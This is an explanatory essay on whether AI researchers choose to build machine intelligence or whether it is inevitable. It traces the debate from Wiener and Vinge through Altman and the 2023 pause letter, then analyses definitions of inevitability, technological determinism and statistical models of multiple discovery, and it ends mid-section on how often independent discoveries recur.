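# Do AI Researchers Choose to Build Machine Intelligence, or Is It Inevitable?

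## What AI researchers have said about having a choice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build one or both. Many of the people doing this work say that someone else would do it if they didn't. Critics call this an excuse, because every step toward such a machine requires a decision that someone could have made differently.

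Whether AI researchers have a choice matters for both responsibility and policy. Suppose an engineer quits and the same model appears on the same date with the same faults. Her refusal meant that she took no part, but it changed nothing else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has taken some consolation from that thought, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot, rejected it. In policy, a government that believes AGI is coming regardless will spend its effort on preparing for it or building it before a rival does, but one that believes a few firms and states could decide otherwise has to ask whether anyone should build it at all. Even if AGI will eventually arrive, the date, the builder and the amount of care taken may still be open.

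### How a frontier model comes to be built

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its engineers begin with a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers after each error. This stage, called pretraining, uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Staff then train the model further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. After they test it, executives decide whether to release it.

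Building machine intelligence takes computing power, data, methods, money and people, each controlled by different parties. Executives contract for computing power with cloud companies and chip makers, while governments decide which chips may cross which borders and where a data center may draw electricity. Laboratory staff select the data, though publishers and courts have some say over what they may use. Researchers choose the methods, many of which they take from published work. Money comes from investors, parent companies and customers. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* puts the investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Laboratories choose whom to hire, and researchers choose where to work. AI researchers therefore have a direct say over methods and their own labor, but much less over the rest, unless they also run the company.

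### From Wiener to Joy, 1947 to 2000

The argument is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Shortly after the Second World War, a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for a US government committee during the war. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that handing over scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He called his protest *pro forma* because the company could ask the government, which owned the paper, for a copy. But he could control his future work, and he did not expect to publish any more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He made the letter public so that other scientists could make their own decisions.

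By November of the same year, Wiener was writing in *Cybernetics* about a whole field he had helped to found, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Here he sounds much more like a believer in inevitability: "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments." He thought they belonged to the age, and that scientists who tried to suppress them would only leave the subject to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The best he and his colleagues could do, he thought, was to help the public understand the work and limit their own efforts to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He had tried to warn American labor unions about automation, and they listened sympathetically but did little more.

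The two statements are compatible because Wiener thought he could choose his own part but not whether the field went ahead. Yet he left some room for choice even there, writing that the arrival of the automatic factory depended only on when people were willing to put into it the kind of effort that wartime engineers had put into radar. If so, its date depended on a decision about funding.

Alan Turing (1951) discussed the consequences of machine intelligence in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program. He expected that once "the machine thinking method has started", machines would before long outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The passage, which Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, predicts what would happen once machine thinking started but does not claim that anyone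 has to start it.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, went further and argued for starting soon. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

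*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" (Good, 1965). Good was giving people a reason to build the machine rather than telling them they had no choice, since there would be no point in urging early construction if the date were already settled.

The full claim of inevitability came from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. He used the word "Singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the first published statement that this event is inevitable to a piece Vinge wrote in 1983. Vinge (1993) added an argument about human society in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for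 a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence is technically possible, and that each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors. Laws or customs that forbid such advances therefore only ensure that someone else gets them first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

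Vinge allowed that the first step of his argument might be false. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, and some researchers thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The last step of his argument is the weak one, because it shows that a ban in one country fails if others ignore it, but not that frightened governments acting together would be unable to enforce one. Vinge did not discuss how they might try.

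A few pages later he qualified this conclusion. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote, comparing the Singularity to an avalanche set off by something small. He argued that people could still set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile to them, though he admitted that it might not be clear how.

Vinge argued from rivalry, and so from what people want and fear, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from a pattern in past progress. As Fisher and Severini describe it, any single technology improves exponentially for a while and then flattens out in an S-shaped curve, but before progress stops, a successor builds on it and improves faster. Together, these curves form steady exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He traces it back to the first chemistry after the Big Bang and forward to a merging of human and machine intelligence in the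 mid-2040s, which he has called humanity's "destiny". The law doesn't include laboratories, investors or governments as causes. Yet past progress came from a great many decisions to fund and build things, and extending the curve assumes that people will go on making them, so the law is a poor way to settle whether anyone has a choice. Extrapolations of this kind also have a long history. Fisher and Severini point out that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the growth in coal output to project that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

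A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's technical forecast but rejected the idea that people had to go along with it. He thought that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as those of his day, enough for the machines Kurzweil had in mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differed from earlier dangers because their products could copy themselves and because small groups could make them without large plants or rare materials. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds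 of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

Joy also addressed the problem of verification, which Vinge had passed over. He wrote that inspectors could tell a nuclear weapons program from a power station reasonably well, but that the new technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses, and companies would be pursuing them everywhere. Checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets, as well as scientists and engineers who were willing to blow the whistle. He thought verification would be difficult but not "unsolvable", and believed that it was not too late to change course, though the last chance was approaching fast. He also wrote that if he came to believe his own work on reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally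 obliged to stop. Within weeks, Max More, a philosopher who championed technological progress, replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's thoughts about relinquishment were "unrealistic".

### Altman's remark and the pause letter

The best-known recent statement comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told the *New York Times*, "Technology happens because it is possible." He said this in 2019, as the journalist Garrison Lovely notes in his newsletter Obsolete, but it reached print in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, recalls the setting, a dinner in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman held up his phone to show the contract, which he had spent months negotiating. Later in the meal he compared his company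 to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb.

Altman was paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design. The closest Oppenheimer line in Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, is about discovery. In his view, usefulness does not explain why scientists make their deepest discoveries, which "are found because it was possible to find them." A law of nature exists before anyone looks for it, but a trained model exists only after someone has paid for the chips. The line also explains only discoveries that people did make, so it doesn't imply that whatever is possible will happen. Joy's essay quotes another remark, from November 1945, in which Oppenheimer held that a scientist must believe in the intrinsic value of knowledge and be "willing to take the consequences", but a person can choose not to hold that belief.

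Altman's own account of OpenAI's early days also fits badly with his maxim. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years*, he said his pitch to the first staff was simply to come and build AGI, and that "I cannot overstate how heretical it was". He said it put off 99% of people and attracted original thinkers. If so few wanted to try, OpenAI's founding looks less inevitable. But DeepMind, a London company founded five years earlier, had the same aim, and others might have joined later as computers grew cheaper.

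In the month that the *Times* printed Altman's remark, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the laboratories would not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, they said. More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of March, according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*.

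The signatories asked all the leading laboratories to pause together, which suggests they thought the choice was a collective one rather than one for each company alone. The laboratories did not pause, but this is weak evidence about whether they had a choice, because they would have carried on whether they were unable to stop or preferred not to. By 2026 the head of at least one of those laboratories was calling for a slower pace.

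Critics have since attacked the idea of inevitability directly. Lovely turns Altman's phrase around in the Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), whose subheading is "Technology happens because people make it happen." He grants that "myriad powerful forces" lie behind people's choices, but maintains that people have redirected such forces before. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate", but the limits he proposes are global, and he says they would need international cooperation.

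### Three positions

One reading of this history is that AGI is inevitable. Vinge and Kurzweil held versions of this view, and Altman's maxim is a short statement of it. It implies that removing any one laboratory, scientist or government would at most delay AGI slightly. Repeated cases of separate groups making the same invention at about the same time would support this view, while a powerful and feasible technology that people left undeveloped for decades would count against it.

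Lovely and others say that people choose to build machine intelligence. In their view, identifiable people signed contracts, picked research problems and took jobs, and different decisions would have changed the outcome or delayed it enough to matter. This view is most convincing where few people were trying and each had large resources, and it becomes less convincing as the number of capable rivals grows.

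It is also possible that individuals cannot prevent machine intelligence from being built, but groups can. If one engineer resigns or one company stops, someone else takes over the work, which would not happen if companies or states stopped together. Wiener believed that a lone scientist who refused would be replaced, and the people who signed the 2023 letter based their request on the belief that stopping together could work. Whether they were right depends on how easily one researcher or laboratory can replace another, and on whether rivals can check that everyone else has stopped.

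## What "inevitable" can mean

Vinge and Wiener each wrote as if a different part of the future were beyond his control. Vinge thought that machines would surpass human intelligence whatever governments did. Wiener thought only that a field of research would go ahead without him. A reader could agree with both and still deny that AGI will arrive by 2030, or that today's companies have to be the ones to build it. Most people who use the word "inevitable" don't define it precisely enough to separate these claims.

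### An exact definition

Pick a date *t* and consider all the ways history could plausibly have gone from there. An outcome *O* is inevitable at *t* if it comes about by some later date *T* in nearly all of them:

inevitability of *O* = the share of plausible histories, branching at *t*, in which *O* occurs by *T*

The share runs from 0 to 1, with more plausible histories given more weight. There is no natural cutoff for "nearly all", but 95% would be reasonable. The answer depends on *O*, *t* and *T*, and on what one holds fixed across the histories.

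A narrower outcome can never have a larger share of histories than a broader one that includes it. Every history in which OpenAI builds the first AGI is also one in which somebody builds AGI, but in some histories somebody else builds it first.

Moving the deadline *T* later can never lower the share. Suppose, for illustration, that each year AGI arrives in 5% of the histories that have not yet reached it. The share that reach it within *n* years is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 19% after four years and 95% after sixty. Someone who calls AGI inevitable and someone who says it probably won't come this decade may therefore be assuming the same yearly rate. But the sixty-year figure depends on the rate staying at 5%. If the rate halved every year, perhaps because governments kept tightening a ban, the share would never reach 10%.

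The starting date matters because people close off alternatives as they go. In *Nature and history*, a study of how historians explain science, Bouterse (2016) writes that if science is contingent, its content in 2065 was much more settled by 2015 than in 1915, because scientists had by then passed up many other paths. In some possible histories of AI that branch from ours in 1950, no one ever builds a large data center. In all those that branch in December 2026, the data centers already exist and the methods are already in print.

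The choice of what to hold fixed is the hardest of these to notice. Bouterse counts something as historically possible if a given description of the past, together with background knowledge, does not rule it out. If the description includes only an attempt to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, he may still survive, and Europe may perhaps avoid the First World War. If it includes his assassination, those histories are ruled out. Similarly, if we hold fixed that several companies and states want AGI and will not cooperate, nearly every possible history includes AGI. If we let their aims vary, fewer do. At the extreme, holding everyone's decisions fixed makes every outcome inevitable, which is true but useless. Kinzel's *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate about whether science could have turned out otherwise, finds that the case for inevitability tends toward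 tautology.

The share also differs from a forecaster's confidence. Suppose one forecaster is 70% sure that today's methods can produce AGI. She thinks nearly every history gets there by 2040 if they can, and none does if they can't. Her colleague is sure they can, but sees a 30% chance that governments will agree to stop. Both forecast about a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, but he thinks the outcome depends on a decision, while she thinks it depends on a fact about the technology that nobody can change.

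The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem offered a related idea in 1997. As Kinzel summarizes it, an outcome is inevitable when different starting points lead to the same result, and contingent when similar starting points lead to different results. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, but one balanced on a ridge can roll down either side. Her definition helps explain why a share is high or low, and it allows for degrees of inevitability.

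### Determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the view that each state of the world is compatible with only one later state. Bouterse argues that determinism and inevitability are almost completely independent, although determinism sounds like the strongest form of inevitability. Two deterministic worlds that differ very slightly in 1914 may become very different afterward, or they may become alike again. Even if earlier causes settled that Altman and his colleagues would found OpenAI, it could still be true that one different conversation would have dissuaded them.

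A true prediction does not make an outcome inevitable either. In *de Fato*, Cicero considered the statement "Epicurus will die at seventy-two." The philosopher did die at that age, so the statement had always been true, but Cicero denied that any fated cause had determined the event. He wrote that people who say a true statement about the future cannot become false "are only explaining the meaning of words." In the same way, "AGI will arrive in 2031" may turn out to have been true all along, even if AGI nearly didn't arrive that year.

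Fatalism is the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does. The ancient case for it is the "idle" or "lazy" argument, which the course notes for the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* set out with the example of an illness. In full it runs:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
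3. One or the other is fated.
4. So calling a doctor makes no difference.

The same reasoning would make any effort pointless. Critics used this reasoning against the Stoics, who believed that an unbroken chain of causes determines everything that happens.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. If the patient is fated to recover, he may recover because he calls a doctor, and then the call is fated too. To use one of Chrysippus's own examples, it makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman. The idle argument goes wrong in the words "whether or not", because an outcome can be certain and still depend on its causes.

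The same error is easy to make about AI. If AGI is certain to arrive by 2040, it will arrive because many thousands of people design chips, write training code and sign contracts. Any one of them may be right that it would arrive without her, but it doesn't follow that it would arrive without all of them.

An outcome can therefore also be both inevitable and chosen. A bakery will almost certainly sell bread tomorrow, even though the baker could choose not to. AGI might likewise occur in 99% of plausible histories because the people who could prevent it almost never want to. They could not then excuse themselves by saying they had been unable to prevent it. Vinge's argument from competition is largely of this kind. Whether AGI is inevitable then depends heavily on whether governments could plausibly agree to stop developing it, which knowing more about computers will not settle.

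### Whether science could have turned out differently

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over a similar question. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain the same results. As Kinzel recounts, Hacking had illustrated the two sides in a book the year before. His example of a believer in contingency was Andrew Pickering, who thought that physicists after the Second World War could have built an equally successful particle physics without quarks. On the other side he put the physicist Steven Weinberg, who thought that physicists would eventually reach the same final theory whatever culture they started from. On a scale from 1 (strong inevitability) to 5 (strong contingency), Hacking gave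 himself a 2.

Kinzel doubts that all the positions fit on a single scale. A claim that science is inevitable or contingent has to specify in what way alternatives are possible, which part of science they concern, how to judge them and how much they differ from the science we have. For example, someone may think that scientists could easily have accepted a different theory in a given decade but would still have reached the current one within a century.

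Hacking's question has two limits when applied to AI. First, he compares successful investigations, so even someone who firmly believes their results are inevitable can accept that people might never have investigated the subject. Second, he counts theories and experimental facts as results, but not technological applications. Perhaps every civilization that studies learning machines closely enough will discover that larger networks trained on more data make fewer errors, but such a civilization might still never pay for a network with a trillion adjustable numbers.

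Nobody can rerun history to measure the share, so all the evidence is indirect, and Kinzel is pessimistic about what it can show. If two groups reach the same theory, a skeptic of inevitability can say that they shared influences, or that their theories matched only after people worked to reconcile them. A believer can explain lasting differences by saying that the groups needed more time. Machines are somewhat easier to judge than theories because we can test whether they work, but groups that build the same machine may still have shared influences.

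### Varieties of technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. The economist Robert Heilbroner treated the two claims separately in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). On the first, he argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so the steam mill has to come after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he noted that separate inventors often reach the same result and that sudden leaps are rare. He also thought technical progress was predictable in principle. He admitted that some past forecasts had been ludicrous, but he believed many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

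Heilbroner also explained why the order might be fixed. Inventors depend on existing knowledge and on industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder, and steam power could not spread until a metalworking industry had grown up around it. Other industries then had to adapt their products, which took capital that societies accumulated slowly. Heilbroner thought this made his hypothesis plausible but did not claim to have proved it.

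A fixed order of steps does not imply that anyone will take the next one. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop technology for production. His example was interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then independently in England. The system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or demand, but it succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labor was expensive. The other half of the theory concerns the effect of machines on society, and there he recommended only a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

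He concluded that determinism itself depends on history. He thought technology looks like an impersonal force in societies that pursue output through markets or central plans and have only rudimentary means of controlling technology. If he was right, a technology can be inevitable under some institutions but not others, and people can change institutions, though slowly.

By 1990 writers were using "technological determinism" in so many ways that the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the uses into three senses. In the normative sense, technology appears to rule because a society has let efficiency and productivity replace ethical and political judgment. In another, technology escapes control because nobody foresees its consequences. In the nomological sense, the only one Bimber thought deserved the name, laws independent of culture fix the course of technology and force society to adapt.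 If a company built AGI because no one on its board ever asked whether it should, that would be determinism only in the normative sense, and a single director who raised the question might change the outcome.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described several strands of his own in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. By "technological politics" he meant that people build their aims into what they make, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots. "Technological momentum" comes from sunk costs, as in American cities that spread out around the car and now have trouble going back. He also included unintended consequences. None of these makes a particular invention inevitable, and technological politics is a form of choice.

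Dafoe's own theory relies on competition. Opponents of determinism have often said that technology only opens a door. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the historian Alex Roland's version, in which people choose both to open the door by inventing something and to go through it. Dafoe replied to 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group may ignore a new machine, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group has to adopt it too or lose resources to that rival. In his main example, Japan gave up firearms for about two centuries but could not hold out once American steamships arrived in 1853.

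This theory is more credible than older versions in which "the Machine" drove history, because it does not require technology to have a will. But it assumes that independent rivals exist and that the technology helps whoever adopts it. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, though he thinks it still constrains states. Jedlička objects that theories in this family leave out organized opposition. He expects people to anticipate advanced AI and to start political movements and conflict before it arrives, which he thinks could slow, reverse or split its development.

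Dafoe also noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to conclude that people were free to choose, while those who study centuries at a time tend to conclude that they weren't. This may be partly because they are considering different outcomes. One historian asks why bicycle frames have their current shape, and another asks why people keep finding faster ways to travel. Faster travel could be inevitable even if the shape of the frame was not.

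The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom does not say when this will happen, who will build the technology, or whether the efforts will continue. A permanent worldwide halt to those efforts would not refute the conjecture, because its condition would not be met. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge's and Kurzweil's certainty with Bostrom's more modest view of a future transformed by superintelligence. Bostrom thinks such a future requires current trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and he considers both likely but not guaranteed.

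### The Mechanize essay

The boldest recent case for inevitability comes from three founders of Mechanize, a company that works toward automating all jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these will only delay its arrival at the bottom. The essay is about full automation, meaning AI that replaces human workers entirely rather than assisting them. Its argument comes down to this:

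1. Inventions converge. Independent inventors and isolated societies keep arriving at the same technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
2. Inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. The computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, by the essay's estimate, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
3. No society forgoes for long a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
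4. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them does not.
5. So full automation will come, and people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

The fourth step rests on an example about cleaning. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The essay also assumes that a machine could in principle do any task. If that is wrong, development would stop short of full automation.

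The argument depends most on the third premise. Convergence shows that people who look for a solution tend to find the same one, and quick invention shows that they find it soon, but neither shows that people cannot decide against pursuing a technology. Barnett and colleagues address two apparent exceptions. They argue that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources do the same job at similar cost, whereas nothing can substitute for nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. They also argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to deliver a competitive advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against the premise.

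Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the premise to technologies that are irreplaceable, fast-acting and overwhelmingly useful, which leaves far fewer historical cases to test it on. Defenders also have to judge a technology's advantage independently of whether people adopted it. Otherwise they can explain away any case of restraint by saying the advantage must have been too small, and the premise becomes another tautology. Barnett and colleagues, like Vinge, argue that a nation that abstains will fall behind the others, but this does not address what would happen if the leading nations abstained together.

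The essay's claims about timing are also in some tension. It allows that people can delay a technology, and it closes by urging readers to accelerate automation and apply for a job at the company. If inventions appear within a couple of years of becoming possible, whatever anyone intends, then one company cannot hasten them by much. If it can hasten them by decades, their timing was not fixed. The argument therefore gives much more support to claims about which technologies will eventually be built than to claims about when.

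*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, agrees that technology largely determines what kind of society people live in, but points out that plenty of water never reaches the lowest point and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Its more serious objection is that the route matters even when the outcome is inevitable. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but the United States left quickly by revolution, Canada and Australia left through a slow transfer of power, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Described broadly, all of these countries reached the same outcome, but the differences would have mattered to an Indian family in 1947.

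### Five claims about machine intelligence

The easiest claim to defend is that machine intelligence will arrive some day, because the outcome is broad and has no deadline. The claim is false only if machine intelligence is impossible, civilization collapses for good, or people stop trying to build it and never start again. A ban that lasted a hundred years and then lapsed would not refute it. But the lack of a deadline also limits the claim's practical use. It would be true even if machine intelligence arrived in 2300, so an engineer or a legislator can learn almost nothing from it about what to do now.

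If the claim is instead that AGI will arrive by 2030, the deadline is only about four years away, and events that would hardly affect the long run could make the claim false. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2029, a two-year delay would be enough. A recession, a war that cut off the supply of chips, a pause for safety or a training method that stopped improving could each cause such a delay. Much also depends on the definition of AGI, since existing models would meet a loose enough one. Under a demanding definition, a person may think arrival by 2030 very likely and still not be justified in calling it inevitable.

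Whether machine intelligence had to take the form of large neural networks depends mostly on the starting date. It is hard to construct a plausible history from December 2026 in which the first AGI doesn't use them, but much easier from 1950. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that the breakthroughs could not have come much before computing was cheap enough, and were unlikely to come much later, because any doctoral student could then have tried them. This supports the view that somebody would have made neural networks work at about the time they did, but it does not rule out that a rival method would have worked as well with the same money and hardware.

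The claim that these particular companies will build AGI is much narrower. If many groups can build it, it is more certain that someone will but less certain that any given company will. A chief executive who says that AGI would arrive just as soon without his company may still think the company affects something other than the date, such as who profits or how carefully the builders work.

The last claim is that people will build AGI unsafely, meaning before they can reliably control what it does. If AGI arrives in 98% of histories and its builders are unready in half of those, it is built unsafely in 49% of histories, which is frightening but far from inevitable. Even if AGI were certain to arrive, showing that it would certainly be built unsafely would take a further premise, such as that competition never leaves enough time for testing. People who argue that competition makes AGI inevitable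 have some reason to accept that premise, because the same competition would also push builders to test less. But anyone who builds AGI because others would build it less carefully has to reject the premise, since their justification works only if AGI is close to inevitable and builders can still affect how carefully it is built.

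## The argument from simultaneous discovery

The Mechanize essay begins its case for inevitability with multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. People used this kind of evidence long before anyone argued about AI. Barnett and colleagues give the example of the telephone. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical designs. If Bell had died young, the world would presumably still have had the telephone. Gray was not necessary either, since Bell got the patent. If most discoveries are like this, individual discoverers matter little, and the explanation must lie in what they had in common, such as existing knowledge, available parts and public demand.

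By the same reasoning, if an AI researcher declines to work on a method, the main effect is that someone else gets the credit for it. But this holds only if simultaneous discoveries are common and the people involved were working independently on what was really the same thing.

### Counting multiples

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 simultaneous discoveries and inventions, drawn mainly from histories of science and invention. They include calculus, oxygen, the telegraph, the typewriter and sunspots, which four observers reported in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas counted at least six claimants for the electric railroad. In a passage that Kevin Kelly quotes in *What Technology Wants* (2010), they asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

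The sociologist Robert Merton reported a larger tally, 264 multiples, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. He noted that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had come upon it, and traces some of its parts back to Francis Bacon.

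Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He held that multiples are "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one", so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. His tally of 264 multiples cannot establish this, because he didn't count the discoveries made only once, and so the tally doesn't show what share of all discoveries were multiples.

### The Poisson model

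In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate what such lists leave out. He imagined blindfolded men reaching at random for apples on a tree. Some apples will have one hand on them, some several, and some none. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed the model and applied it to a much longer list.

Suppose that many people might make a given discovery during some period, that each has only a small chance, and that none of them influences the others. If *m* of them succeed on average, the probability that exactly *k* succeed follows the Poisson distribution:

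P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

The probability of a double is therefore e⁻ᵐ*m*²/2 and that of a triple is e⁻ᵐ*m*³/6. Dividing the second by the first leaves *m*/3, which means that a list containing only multiples is enough to estimate *m*. In Merton's tally the ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so *m* is about 0.85. With *m* in hand, the model also gives the number of discoveries that one person made and the number that nobody made:

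| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected number, given 179 doubles | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 490 | – |
| 1 | 36% | 419 | – |
| 2 | 16% | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 4% | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 1% | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | under 1% | 2 | 6 |
| 6 or more | under 1% | 0.3 | 11 |

On these figures, about 43% of possible discoveries went unmade during the period, though people may have made them later. Single discoveries are more than twice as common as doubles and make up 63% of all discoveries made. If that is right, multiples are frequent but still a minority.

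Simonton's result does not show that discoveries are inevitable, though it is sometimes taken to favor that view. *What Technology Wants* presents the Poisson pattern as evidence that who finds what is essentially random, as one would expect if inventors were interchangeable. But who makes a discovery can be random even if it isn't certain that anyone will make it. For near certainty, the Poisson mean *m* would have to be much higher. If it were 5, fewer than 1 in 100 possible discoveries would go unmade, and discoveries made exactly twice would outnumber those made once by five to two.

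The model matches the doubles and triples perfectly only because those counts were used to set *m*. It fits the rest badly, predicting 0.3 cases with six or more discoverers where Merton found 11. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in Merton's data, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples and in two modern datasets. The likely reason is that *m* varies between problems, since thousands of people may be working on one while hardly anyone has noticed another.

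Merton's claim fails even allowing for this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any mixture of different values of *m* that yields 179 doubles and 51 triples must also yield at least 419 singles and 490 unmade discoveries. Those singles would outnumber all 264 multiples that Merton found. Historians have probably missed more doubles than triples, since a discovery with three claimants leaves more traces, and adding the missing doubles would raise the estimate of singles further.

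Merton's better defense was that "all singleton discoveries are imminent multiples." Researchers usually drop a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, so the second discovery they would have made never appears in the record. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described dropping problems when he saw other authors following the same line.

*Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about mathematical proofs, builds this into the Poisson model by counting a second proof as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. If other people would find the proof at an average rate of λ per year and the news takes *u* years to reach them, the chance of an independent second proof is 1 − e^(−λ*u*). At a rate of one every two years, the chance is 39% if news takes a year to travel but 1% if it takes a week, although the first mathematician is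 equally replaceable in both cases. Counts of finished multiples therefore understate how easily someone else could have made a discovery, and the error is worse now that researchers post their results online within days. Merton's claim remains possible but unproved, because nobody has a good count of the discoveries that people abandoned.

### How often researchers duplicate one another

A more direct approach is to start with a whole population of discoveries and count how many had a second discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do so. The best comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared data bank, usually in confidence, before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to find cases where separate teams had unknowingly worked on closely related proteins.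 This had happened for 2.9% of the proteins. If that figure is typical and the Poisson model holds, *m* is about 0.06 rather than 0.85.

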